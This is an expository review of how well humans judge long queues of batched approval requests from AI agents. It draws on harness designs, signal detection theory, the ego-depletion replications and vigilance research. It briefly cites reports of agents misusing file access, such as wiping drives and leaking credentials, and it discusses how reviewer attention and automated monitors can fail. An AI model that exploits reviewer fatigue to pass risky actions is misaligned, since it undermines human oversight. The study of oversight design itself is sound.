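# Decision quality across long queues of batched approvals

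## What it means to approve an agent's actions in a batch

In batched approval, an AI agent's requests for permission accumulate and one person decides them all in a single sitting. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands on a computer, changing files, sending messages and moving money. Some of these actions are hard to reverse, so the software around the model holds them until a person approves or rejects them. A person who answers forty such requests in a row may not judge the fortieth as well as the first. Psychologists, economists and radiologists were studying whether judgment gets worse over a series of decisions long before agents existed, and their findings bear on how agent software should present its requests.

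### How requests reach a person

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that coding agents run. The model writes a tool call, such as an instruction to delete a file. A program called the harness executes the call and returns the result, then the model writes the next call. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the harness can stop before any call to ask the user for approval. Asking is worthwhile because agents can do serious damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including wiped drives and leaked credentials. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was permanent.

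Harnesses ask for approval of only some actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the person. People still approve some actions, because users can write rules that force a prompt, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the program goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 asked for approval at run time.

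Most of those 15 ask about one command or tool call at a time. This request for a person to allow or refuse a specific action is called a permission prompt. It appears during the work and usually halts it. According to Wang and colleagues, a single instruction to "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of these prompts.

Requests can also collect in a list. For that to happen, something has to let them accumulate, because an agent that freezes at its first request will never raise a second. Several agents may share one person, or the model may write several calls in a single turn. Or the agent may carry on with other work while it waits, a design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) calls non-blocking approval. Products differ in what they do with the resulting list:

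- LangChain's toolkit for building agents gathers every call from one model turn that needs review, and the person answers them in order. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* gives this "batched" mode as the default but recommends separate requests for new agents, and the company plans to make those the default.
- TanStack's library for chat interfaces sends no answers until every item has one, as TanStack's *Multiple Interrupts* explains, so one hard request holds up the easy ones beside it.
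- Pizza Bot, an open-source application for running agents in the background, puts paused work in an Action queue modelled on an email inbox. The user can answer an hour later from another device, according to AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents*.

TanStack's example screen has an "Approve all" button, and *Reviewing your action queue* describes a product that offers "Execute All" once two actions are pending. Pressing such a button is one decision, no matter how many actions it approves.

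Zhong and colleagues built a variant in which the agent works on a staged copy of the files. At the end, the user reviews the accumulated changes and keeps or discards them. The user can therefore see what the commands did instead of guessing from their text. Staging cannot undo the agent's reading a secret, so the system still prompts the user immediately when the agent tries to read sensitive files.

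Plan approval moves the decision to the start. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and explores, writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. When accepting the plan, the user chooses whether the edits will run in auto mode or come up for approval one by one, so the plan can replace the later prompts or just precede them. Because the plan is written before the exact commands exist, it is easier to read than fifty commands, but the user is approving only what the agent intends to do.

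### What batching saves and what it costs

Designers batch because interruptions are expensive. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, put prices on the parts of this problem in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. Their agents ask clarifying questions, not for approval, but the accounting carries over. Leaving out what the agents spend on looking things up for themselves, the total cost is

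Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ κᵢNᵢ + ηH

where Cᵢ is how long task i takes to finish and wᵢ is the price of each period of delay, Nᵢ is the number of questions about that task and κᵢ the price of interrupting the person with one, H is the number of answers the person gives and η the price of an answer. The model charges κ for every question. A batch that announces itself once would pay it once, leave the answering cost roughly where it was, and push up the delay.

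Suppose twenty agents each raise one request, three minutes apart, and their owner answers all of them at the end of the hour. She is interrupted once instead of twenty times. The requests wait about half an hour on average, so the agents are idle for nearly ten hours in total if they have nothing else to do. At thirty seconds a request, she also has to make decisions for ten minutes without a break. The model leaves out this last burden because it assumes that every human answer is correct, no matter how many came before it.

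Some developers plan for slow approvals. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after a day, and gives up after seven days. But of the five harnesses that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers in its tests, four wait without any limit. Batches also form when people don't respond. LangChain first tried sending its background agents' messages through Slack, where a few unanswered notifications turned into a backlog, according to its *Introducing ambient agents*.

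Asking less often is an alternative to batching requests. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service agents to one to three questions per task. A measure of the demand on the user's attention fell by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. However, the users were simulated, and the limit did not apply to confirmations required by policy, a category that includes many approvals.

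### Four things called "too many decisions"

Complaints about approval overload tend to run together four quantities that can move separately.

Queue position is the number of decisions a reviewer has already made in the same sitting, and time on task is how long the sitting has lasted. The two rise together only if the pace holds steady. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each request reaches position 60 in four minutes, while one who reads carefully may need two hours. Daily volume is the total number of decisions across all of a day's sittings. Sixty approvals count as the same daily volume whether they are made in one sitting or in six sittings of ten, but in sittings of ten the reviewer never gets past position nine. Item size matters too, since a plan, a long shell command or an 800-line code change can be too much even for a reviewer who has decided nothing else all day.

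Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard program that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the busier reviewer may be less safe. Although this comparison is about daily volume, the reviewer's reliability in his simulation depends on a running count of reviews, regardless of time, breaks or the length of the items. Reliability is perfect up to some capacity, then falls by two percentage points with each further review to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it is 70% at a count of 40 and reaches the floor at 65. Turan states that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data from people, so it illustrates the concern but is not evidence for it.

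The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A break shortens the sitting but doesn't change the day's total. Splitting a large change makes each item smaller but the queue longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends separately tracking approvals per hour, the age of the queue and the time spent on each item.

There are also three explanations for why a reviewer might get worse, and each involves a different quantity. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions makes later ones worse, or pushes them toward an easy default. The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or warning that someone has seen many times. The industry term "approval fatigue" covers all three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes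 it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, which any of the three could cause.

### Measuring how well someone decides

Two rates describe a reviewer's record. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. (Work on agent security often reports a miss rate or false-negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate.)

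Signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out for vigilance research, turns these two rates into two more informative numbers. Imagine that each request leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, weak or strong. Harmful requests leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones, so it captures how well the person tells them apart. The response threshold, c, is how strong an impression must be before the person refuses. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, then

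d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to refuse.

Suppose 4 of 200 requested actions are harmful. Reviewer A catches 3 of the 4 and refuses 10 of the 196 safe ones. Reviewer B catches 2 harmful actions and refuses 2 safe ones.

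| | Harmful caught (of 4) | Safe refused (of 196) | Requests approved | Decisions correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 10 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 2 | 98% | 98% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% | none | none |
| Makes no mistakes | 4 | 0 | 98% | 100% | none | none |

(The formulas give no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1.)

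A and B are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but B wants more evidence before refusing and so lets through twice as many harmful actions. A makes one miss and ten false alarms, while B makes two misses and two false alarms, so B does better only if a miss is less than eight times as bad as a false alarm. Turan treats letting a catastrophic action through as fifty times as bad as a needless query. He chose that figure rather than measuring it, but A is much the better reviewer at any ratio close to it.

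Accuracy is nearly useless for judging reviewers here. Someone who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time, which beats A and ties B. The approval rate is no better, since B and the flawless reviewer both approve 98%. So the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts cannot by itself show whether people read them.

A falling detection rate is also ambiguous. If one person worked like A in the morning and like B in the afternoon, detection would drop from 75% to 50% with no loss of discrimination. The false alarm rate can distinguish the two cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when sensitivity declines, false alarms rise as detection falls, whereas a reviewer who has become more reluctant to refuse produces fewer detections and fewer false alarms. This test fails if false alarms start near zero, because they have no room to fall,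 which is a problem for research on approvals, where people refuse very little.

Detection can even fall while discrimination improves. In figures Anthropic published for an early version of its automated reviewer, a fast first filter caught 93.4% of a set of overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic. With a slower second check added, the system caught 83% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. The formulas give a d′ of about 2.9 for the first filter and 3.6 for the full system. The set held only 52 overeager actions, so neither value is precise. Small numbers of harmful items are a recurring problem. If Reviewer A had missed one more action, her d′ would have been 1.6 instead of 2.3.

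### Why the order of cases can mislead

Comparing early decisions with late ones can show whether judgment declines along a queue, but only if the early and late cases are alike. There are three common reasons why they might not be.

The cases may not come in random order. Somebody may have sorted the list by urgency, age or which agent raised the request, and an agent usually does setup near the start of its work and deployment near the end. A reviewer may therefore refuse more requests at position 50 because more of them are for deployments.

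The mix of cases can also change during a sitting, even when nobody has sorted them. Each time a user clicks "always allow" on a routine command, that command drops out of the rest of the session, so the remaining prompts are more unusual and possibly more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer always catches 90% of blatant hazards and 30% of subtle ones. If three quarters of the early hazards are blatant and only one quarter of the late ones are, detection falls from 75% to 45% although the reviewer has not changed. A change in prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, can also shift the reviewer's threshold by itself.

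Seeded test items deal with much of this. The tester places known bad actions in the queue and blocks them before they can do anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this practice for checking whether reviewers have stopped looking. If the tester also randomizes each item's position, hazards early and late in the queue become comparable.

Random placement does not correct for sittings that end because of the cases in them. A reviewer who meets an alarming request may stop to investigate it, and one who sees a tedious request coming may take lunch first. Either habit makes the cases just before and after a break unlike the rest. It also means that only some sittings reach position 50, quite possibly those with easy requests or quick reviewers, so a seeded item there tests only the reviewers who get that far.

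## Why deciding might tire people: theories and depletion experiments

Decision fatigue is a hypothesis about what happens to later decisions, but it doesn't explain why. There are three competing explanations. Ego depletion is the theory that self-control and choice draw on one limited mental resource that use runs down. According to opportunity-cost theories, people tire of a task because other things they could be doing come to seem more worthwhile. In the economic theory of rational inattention, getting information takes mental effort, and people rely more on habit when it takes more effort. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether a break or a bonus would help someone who is forty requests into a queue.

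### Three accounts of mental fatigue

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister developed the idea of ego depletion with his students in the 1990s. In *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007) compare self-control to a muscle that tires with exertion, and argue that the tiredness carries over to unrelated tasks. In an early experiment, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. In another, people who had just finished a demanding task were more likely to choose whichever response was passive.

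The original theory was that performance fell as mental fuel ran low. It had to account for the finding that incentives could restore performance. Baumeister recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that depleted people could perform well when offered a good reward, though they were even more depleted afterwards. He concluded that people conserve the energy they have left. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) accepted that the model needed updating. If people do ration effort, a reviewer who sees sixty requests waiting might put in less effort from the first one.

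The opportunity-cost theory, which the psychologist Robert Kurzban helped to develop, does not rely on a mental resource that runs out. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) summarize its central idea in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*: the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. A reviewer who thinks carefully about a shell command has less attention for her own code or inbox. As the queue gets duller and the inbox fuller, the next command feels harder to think about, although she is as capable of it as before. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist and prominent critic of ego depletion, similarly argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able.

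Rational inattention turns this trade-off into an equation. A reviewer starts with beliefs about what agents usually ask for and can spend effort to learn more about a particular request. She should stop when further information costs more than the better decision is worth. The best strategy gives these probabilities:

P(a | s) = p(a)·exp(v(a,s)/λ) ÷ Σ_b p(b)·exp(v(b,s)/λ)

Here P(a | s) is the chance that the reviewer gives answer a when the request is really of kind s (harmful or harmless). p(a) is how often she gives that answer across all requests, v(a,s) is what the answer is worth for a request of kind s, and λ is the penalty per unit of information. The sum runs over the available answers. When λ is close to zero, she nearly always gives the better answer. When λ is very large, the exponentials approach 1, and she gives each answer at its habitual rate whatever the request contains.

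With only two answers, the rule for a harmful request comes down to

refusal odds = (habitual refusal rate ÷ habitual approval rate) × exp(Δ/λ)

where Δ is how much more refusing is worth than approving. Take a reviewer who approves 97% of requests, the rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's prompts, and let refusing a harmful action be worth 5 units more than approving it. If λ is 1, the odds are (0.03/0.97)·exp(5), or about 4.6, and she refuses about 82% of harmful actions. If the cost of thinking doubles to 2, the odds drop to about 0.38 and she refuses about 27%, although neither her habits nor the stakes have changed.

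Holding the habitual rate at 97% simplifies the full model, in which that rate is part of the best strategy, and the simplification makes a large difference here. Suppose that approving a harmless action is also worth 5 units more than refusing it. A reviewer with λ = 1 then refuses 3% of all requests only if about 3.6% of them are harmful. If λ rises to 2 and the share of harmful requests stays the same, in the full model she approves everything unread, because the benefit of looking no longer justifies the effort. The fixed-habit version may still describe a single sitting better, since habits formed over weeks probably don't reset between one request and the next.

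Neither version explains why λ should rise along a queue. Andersson and colleagues added the assumption that it does, reasoning that tired people find it harder to take in and weigh information. They tested the idea on Swedish telephone nurses and found no drift toward habit.

### Breaks, rewards and the direction of error

Practice may instead improve people's decisions as they work through a queue. Somebody who has judged forty of an agent's requests knows what its normal commands look like, so an odd one should stand out more than it would have at the start. The table lists this practice prediction alongside the other three.

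| | Effect of a break | Effect of a reward for accuracy | Errors late in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Restores the resource | Helps for now, with worse performance afterwards | More easy or passive answers |
| Opportunity cost | Helps if other tasks lose their pull, for instance because the reviewer has dealt with them | Restores effort, with no debt to repay | More answers that need little thought |
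| Rational inattention | Helps if it makes thinking cheaper | Offsets the higher cost of thinking | More of the reviewer's habitual answer |
| Practice | Changes little, since skill outlasts a lunch break | Changes little | Fewer misses and fewer false alarms |

All three fatigue accounts are now compatible with a reward helping, so a bonus that improves late decisions would do little to distinguish them. The reviewer's decisions after the bonus ends are more informative, because only ego depletion implies that they will be worse than if she had received no bonus. In the rational-inattention rule with a fixed habit, only the ratio Δ/λ matters, so doubling the stakes exactly cancels a doubling of λ and returns the reviewer to 82%.

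Breaks can help to separate fatigue from practice. Within a sitting, the two could offset each other, so that the quality of a reviewer's decisions stays the same even as she tires. Her first decisions after a break would then be better than her last ones before it, because she would return rested and keep what she had learned. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2023) use breaks this way in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, reasoning that if depletion theories are right, decisions should change after a recess.

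The direction of error is harder to predict. Researchers have attributed both a drift toward the default answer and a drift toward the cautious answer to decision fatigue. In many jobs those are the same answer, but for a permission prompt the easy answer is usually yes and the cautious one is no. It also depends on the software's design, because if doing nothing leaves the agent waiting, the passive response isn't an approval. Andersson and colleagues complain that the predicted direction is seldom obvious before a study and easy to rationalize after it. Researchers testing for decision fatigue in approvals would have to specify a direction in advance.

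### Experiments on choosing

Many depletion experiments begin by having people resist a temptation or follow awkward rules. In *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (2008), Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues had people make choices instead, which is closer to working through a queue of approvals. In one experiment, 30 students either made 292 choices, mostly between products such as T-shirts and scented candles, or only rated products. All of them were then given twenty small cups of a vinegary drink and offered a nickel for each one they drank. The choosers drank 2.1 ounces on average and the raters drank 7.7. In another experiment, with 25 students, choosers kept an arm in ice water for 28 seconds, while students who had written comments on advertisements lasted 67 seconds. Both effects are very large, at around one standard deviation or more.

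Two of the laboratory experiments measured both how long and how well students worked afterwards, and their results differ. In one, students who had spent eight minutes picking college courses practised arithmetic for 8.4 of the next 15 minutes, while students who had only read about the courses practised for 11.4. The two groups got similar numbers of problems right. In the other, students who had made choices about how their psychology course would run gave up on multiplication problems after 14.7 minutes, compared with 17.8 for students who had only read the material, and made more errors per problem attempted. The team also questioned 58 shoppers at a mall and found that those who reported more decision making solved fewer sums, even after allowing for how long they had been shopping. But shoppers who deliberate a lot may differ from other people in ways unrelated to fatigue.

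One experiment tried to isolate the act of choosing. Sixty-four students went through the pages for customizing a computer on Dell's website. Some clicked on options already marked on a printout, some formed preferences without selecting anything, and some made their own selections. The three groups then worked on anagrams for 571, 514 and 379 seconds respectively. Clicking through somebody else's selections resembles approving prompts without reading them, so if the result holds, conscientious reviewers will tire more than those who approve everything automatically. However, the result was only marginal after the first 52 students, and the team then recruited 12 more. Adding participants after seeing the data makes a false positive more likely.

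Only one of the experiments varied the amount of choosing. Students spent no time, 4 minutes or 12 minutes picking items for an online wedding registry, and were then shown a video that was mostly static. The experimenters timed how long they waited before telling anyone. Those who had chosen for 12 minutes waited longer than those who had made no choices. After 4 minutes of choosing, the wait depended on whether students had expected to enjoy the task. This passivity is closer to careless approval than how long people can hold an arm in cold water, but the students who made more choices also spent longer choosing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of queue position from that of time on task.

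### The replications

In 2010 the evidence for ego depletion still looked strong. A meta-analysis of 198 comparisons found an effect of d = 0.62, where d is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts how Carter and McCullough corrected these data for publication bias. Small, imprecise studies tend to report bigger effects, and their method extrapolates from this pattern to what a perfectly precise study would find. After the correction, the effect disappeared and even changed sign.

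Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, then had 23 laboratories run one standard procedure on 2,141 people. They preregistered it, which means that they fixed the methods and analysis in advance. Participants did a first task that did or did not demand self-control, followed by a second task that demanded it from everyone. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found a significant effect in the predicted direction and one found a significant effect the other way, according to the science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*

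Baumeister and Vohs replied that they had accepted the task under pressure and that it was not a definitive test. Neuroskeptic granted that researchers had used it less than older tasks, but doubted that the pair would have questioned it if the results had been positive.

The next large test took the complaint seriously. Kathleen Vohs and Brandon Schmeichel, who had both worked on the 2008 choice experiments, led it. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked specialists in depletion to nominate tasks, and had the participating laboratories judge which would work best. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures:

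- In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, the depletion group had to follow a more complicated rule that depended on nearby vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of them impossible, for as long as they cared to.
- In 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip. The depletion group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

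The result was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more likely under the hypothesis of no effect than under the hypothesis of an effect centred on d = 0.30. The preregistered rules had excluded 30% of participants, far more than expected. With all participants included, the effect was statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.08), and the comparison of the two hypotheses became inconclusive.

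### Was the first task too weak?

Defenders of ego depletion consistently respond to these failures by arguing that the first task did not deplete people. Baumeister argues that a study tests the theory only if it creates the depleted state, and that almost no study has done so without finding the predicted effects. He adds that Junhua Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data found the predicted effect among the participants who were depleted.

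The 2021 data give this reply some support. People in the depletion groups rated their first task much more effortful than the control groups did (d = 1.64) but only slightly more tiring (d = 0.24), and the effect was larger among those who reported more fatigue. That last finding is hard to rely on because people were not assigned to feel tired, so those who did may differ from the rest in other ways. They also reported their fatigue after the second task, when those who had just given up early might well have said they were tired. The procedure that felt harder also did not produce the bigger effect. Avoiding two letters raised perceived effort by 3.09 standard deviations and changed the estimates by 0.01, while the crossing-out rule raised effort by 0.46 and changed tracing performance by 0.12.

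The 2021 test by Vohs and colleagues also produced some evidence against the opportunity-cost side. Inzlicht and Schmeichel had argued in 2012 that exertion lowers motivation for what follows, but the depletion groups in the test reported as much motivation on the second task as the control groups did.

A stronger first task eventually produced a clear result. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave people 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a flash instead of toward it. The participants then did a Go/No-go task, responding to one signal and holding back on another. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between d = 0.31 and 0.35, with no measurable variation between samples. At that size, the average person in the tired group does worse than about 63% of the control group, compared with about 52% in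 the 2021 test.

Baumeister considers the debate over ego depletion settled, and in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* he calls the effect possibly the best-replicated finding in social psychology. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review he wrote with colleagues, had already described its replicability as well established. He also claims that an editor had the positive result of one multi-laboratory test buried in a supplement. If he means the 2021 test, its abstract does report the significant full-sample effect, though the details are in the supplement.

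Inzlicht finds the 2025 experiment as convincing as results in psychology get, but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. It used forty minutes of hard work, so it doesn't test Baumeister's original claim that a few minutes of self-control could use up a special resource. Inzlicht thinks the experiment lends no support to the more than 1,000 earlier depletion studies, most of which used brief tasks, and that researchers must retest each of those findings. He estimates that detecting an effect of this size takes about 320 people, and none of the 2008 choice experiments had more than 110.

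Inzlicht has the stronger argument. The two men now agree that long, hard mental work impairs performance on a later task, and their remaining dispute is mostly about the mechanism and who was right in 1998. But the evidence that a few minutes of choosing also impairs later performance still rests on small experiments from before preregistration became common. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) traces the concept of decision fatigue to ego depletion and notes that newer accounts emphasize shifts in motivation and attention more than a depleted resource.

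### From a second task to the fortieth decision

Even if the depletion effect were well established, it would be only indirect evidence about approvals. The standard experiment gives people two deliberately different tasks in a row, because the theory is that different activities draw on a shared resource. A reviewer's fortieth request resembles the previous thirty-nine, so she has had practice at the task, unlike the participants in these experiments. The experiments also compare groups after a single change of task rather than tracking each person's judgment from one decision to the next, so they cannot show whether judgment declines steadily, drops suddenly or stays level until some limit.

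Most of the 2008 outcomes measured endurance, meaning how long people put up with cold water, a foul drink or an insoluble puzzle. Stopping early on an impossible puzzle is arguably good judgment. Endurance is relevant to approvals, since a reviewer has to keep reading when she would like to stop, but nobody in these experiments had to tell harmful items from harmless ones. The arithmetic results come closest to measuring accuracy, and they conflict. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, a 2024 experiment, tested later decisions using economic games. Behavior changed clearly in only one of several games, a contest over whether to fight or yield, and there was no clear change in how people divided money.

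The Go/No-go task used by Dang and colleagues has a structure closer to approval, because people must hold back a response they would otherwise give. A reviewer who has clicked "allow" thirty-nine times has to do something similar when the fortieth request is dangerous. But the task uses simple signals and doesn't require reading or knowing what a command would do, so a reviewer could be very good at holding back responses and still miss that a script deletes the wrong folder.

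Approval queues also differ from the experiments in duration. Forty requests at thirty seconds each take twenty minutes, well short of the 30 to 40 minutes of continuous strain behind the one robust result. At four seconds each, they take under three minutes, less than the brief first tasks that had almost no effect in the large replications. If quality does fall that early in a queue, depletion is unlikely to be the reason. Boredom or the habit of finding nothing wrong would be a more plausible explanation.

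## Watching for rare events: vigilance experiments

Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, so its reviewer spends most of her time watching for rare problems. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. Their standard finding, the vigilance decrement, is that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. It is a better candidate than ego depletion for explaining bad decisions late in a queue, because researchers replicate it routinely and it can appear within minutes.

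### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to the National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on.

Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved one step around a plain white surface every second, and had to report the occasional skipped step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or about one in 150.

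Detection fell by about 10 percent over the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and Martín-Arévalo, 2025) describes the same steep early drop and steadier decline.

Later work confirmed that most of the decline in detection comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He harshly criticized the studies because almost all left out critical details of their conditions, and many averaged results over periods of up to 30 minutes, which hid the period of fastest decline. He later estimated that at least half of the final loss occurs within 15 minutes, a figure cited in the National Academies Press chapter.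 Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task with an even faster decline, in which people watch a stream of pictures for any that stay on screen slightly too long, and detection falls within three minutes.

If approving requests were like watching Mackworth's clock, a reviewer who spent twenty minutes on forty requests would show most of the decline in detection before she finished.

### When the loss is larger

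The most influential summary of this research is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in detail in *The vigilance decrement*. The meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, and compared people's sensitivity (d′ or a similar measure) in the first and last periods of a watch. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with a mean effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. These numbers aren't comparable with the d = 0.06 from the depletion replications, because See's team divided each change by the error in repeated measurements of the same people, which is usually smaller than the spread between people.

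The size of the loss depended on how three features of the task combined:

- Event rate is the number of items per minute, whether or not they are signals.
- In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is present at once, as when someone listens for a tone inside a burst of noise. In a successive task, people must compare each item with a standard they remember, such as the usual loudness of a tone.
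- Sensory tasks turn on physical differences like brightness. Cognitive tasks turn on symbols such as digits.

For successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss grew from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous cognitive tasks, it grew from near zero to 0.5. For the other two combinations, the predicted loss was slightly smaller at faster event rates. See's team also found that sensitivity was lower overall on harder tasks and declined more.

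A shell command consists of symbols, so approving one is a cognitive task. The task is arguably successive if the reviewer has to remember what she asked the agent to do, and closer to simultaneous if her instructions appear beside the command. But these categories come from experiments with tones and digits, so it would be rash to use See's regression to predict an effect for approvals.

### Does sensitivity fall, or does the threshold rise?

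Reporting a signal in a vigilance experiment is like refusing a request in a review queue, so a fall in detection can again come from lower sensitivity or from a higher threshold for reporting.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether detections decline during a watch because observers' threshold for reporting a signal rises or because their sensitivity falls. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a rising threshold, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported falling sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out, however, that detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's study. By 1977 opinion favored the threshold explanation. John Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, concluded that studies consistently found the threshold growing stricter, and that when sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then narrowed the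 conditions for a loss of sensitivity to successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly one item every 2.5 seconds or faster. See's meta-analysis shifted opinion back toward sensitivity by finding such losses in many other kinds of task.

In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses in sensitivity were artifacts of very low false alarm rates. For example, if a reviewer's true d′ stays at 3.5 throughout a sitting while her threshold c rises from 1.0 to 1.5, her detection rate falls from 77% to 60% and her false alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.06%. With 100 harmless requests in each half of the sitting, she will probably make no false alarms in either half. To get a finite d′, a researcher has to replace the zero in both halves with a small value such as 0.5%. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.3 to 2.8 although her sensitivity has not changed, and the calculated threshold rises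 by only half the true amount.

Thomson's team tested the idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the team analyzed all responses together, but not when they compared only targets and lures. The threshold rose in both analyses.

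Fraulini and colleagues replied that this critique had theoretical and methodological problems. Klein and Feltmate agree that the critique ignored large parts of the literature. But they cite a large 2021 study in which sensitivity declined only among participants whose false alarm rate was already close to zero, as Thomson's argument predicts.

A third possibility is that people sometimes stop attending altogether. Someone whose mind is elsewhere makes fewer detections and fewer false alarms, which the usual statistics register as a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Researchers can separate lapses from changes in threshold or sensitivity by varying how obvious the signals are. A reviewer with a high threshold will still refuse a command that plainly wipes a disk, but one whose attention has lapsed is as likely to miss it as a subtle hazard. McCarley and Yamani used this method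 in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. When another team applied it to the large 2021 study, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for lower sensitivity.

The newest experiments also conflict. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, gave the task with overlong pictures to 56 people, who responded only when they thought they saw a target. Sensitivity fell and the threshold rose. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people judge every picture as short or long, which separates a judgment of "short" from a failure to respond. Detections and false alarms both declined, the threshold (c) rose by about 0.07 with each block of roughly five minutes, and sensitivity (d′) showed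 no clear change. People also skipped more pictures as time went on, but that did not cause the shift in threshold.

A rising threshold is therefore the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement, and lapses probably add to it. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artifacts but think that dismissing them all is unwarranted. Of Skinner's two experiments, the 2026 one is more relevant to approvals because its participants, like reviewers, had to answer every item.

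### Why people stop detecting signals

The traditional explanation was underload, the idea that watching a clock is so undemanding that people become underaroused and miss things. Grier (2003) contrasts this view with later findings that people rate vigilance tasks as hard mental work. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, reports a similar result from a more recent online monitoring experiment, in which people rated their mental effort at 80 out of 100 and time pressure at only 23.

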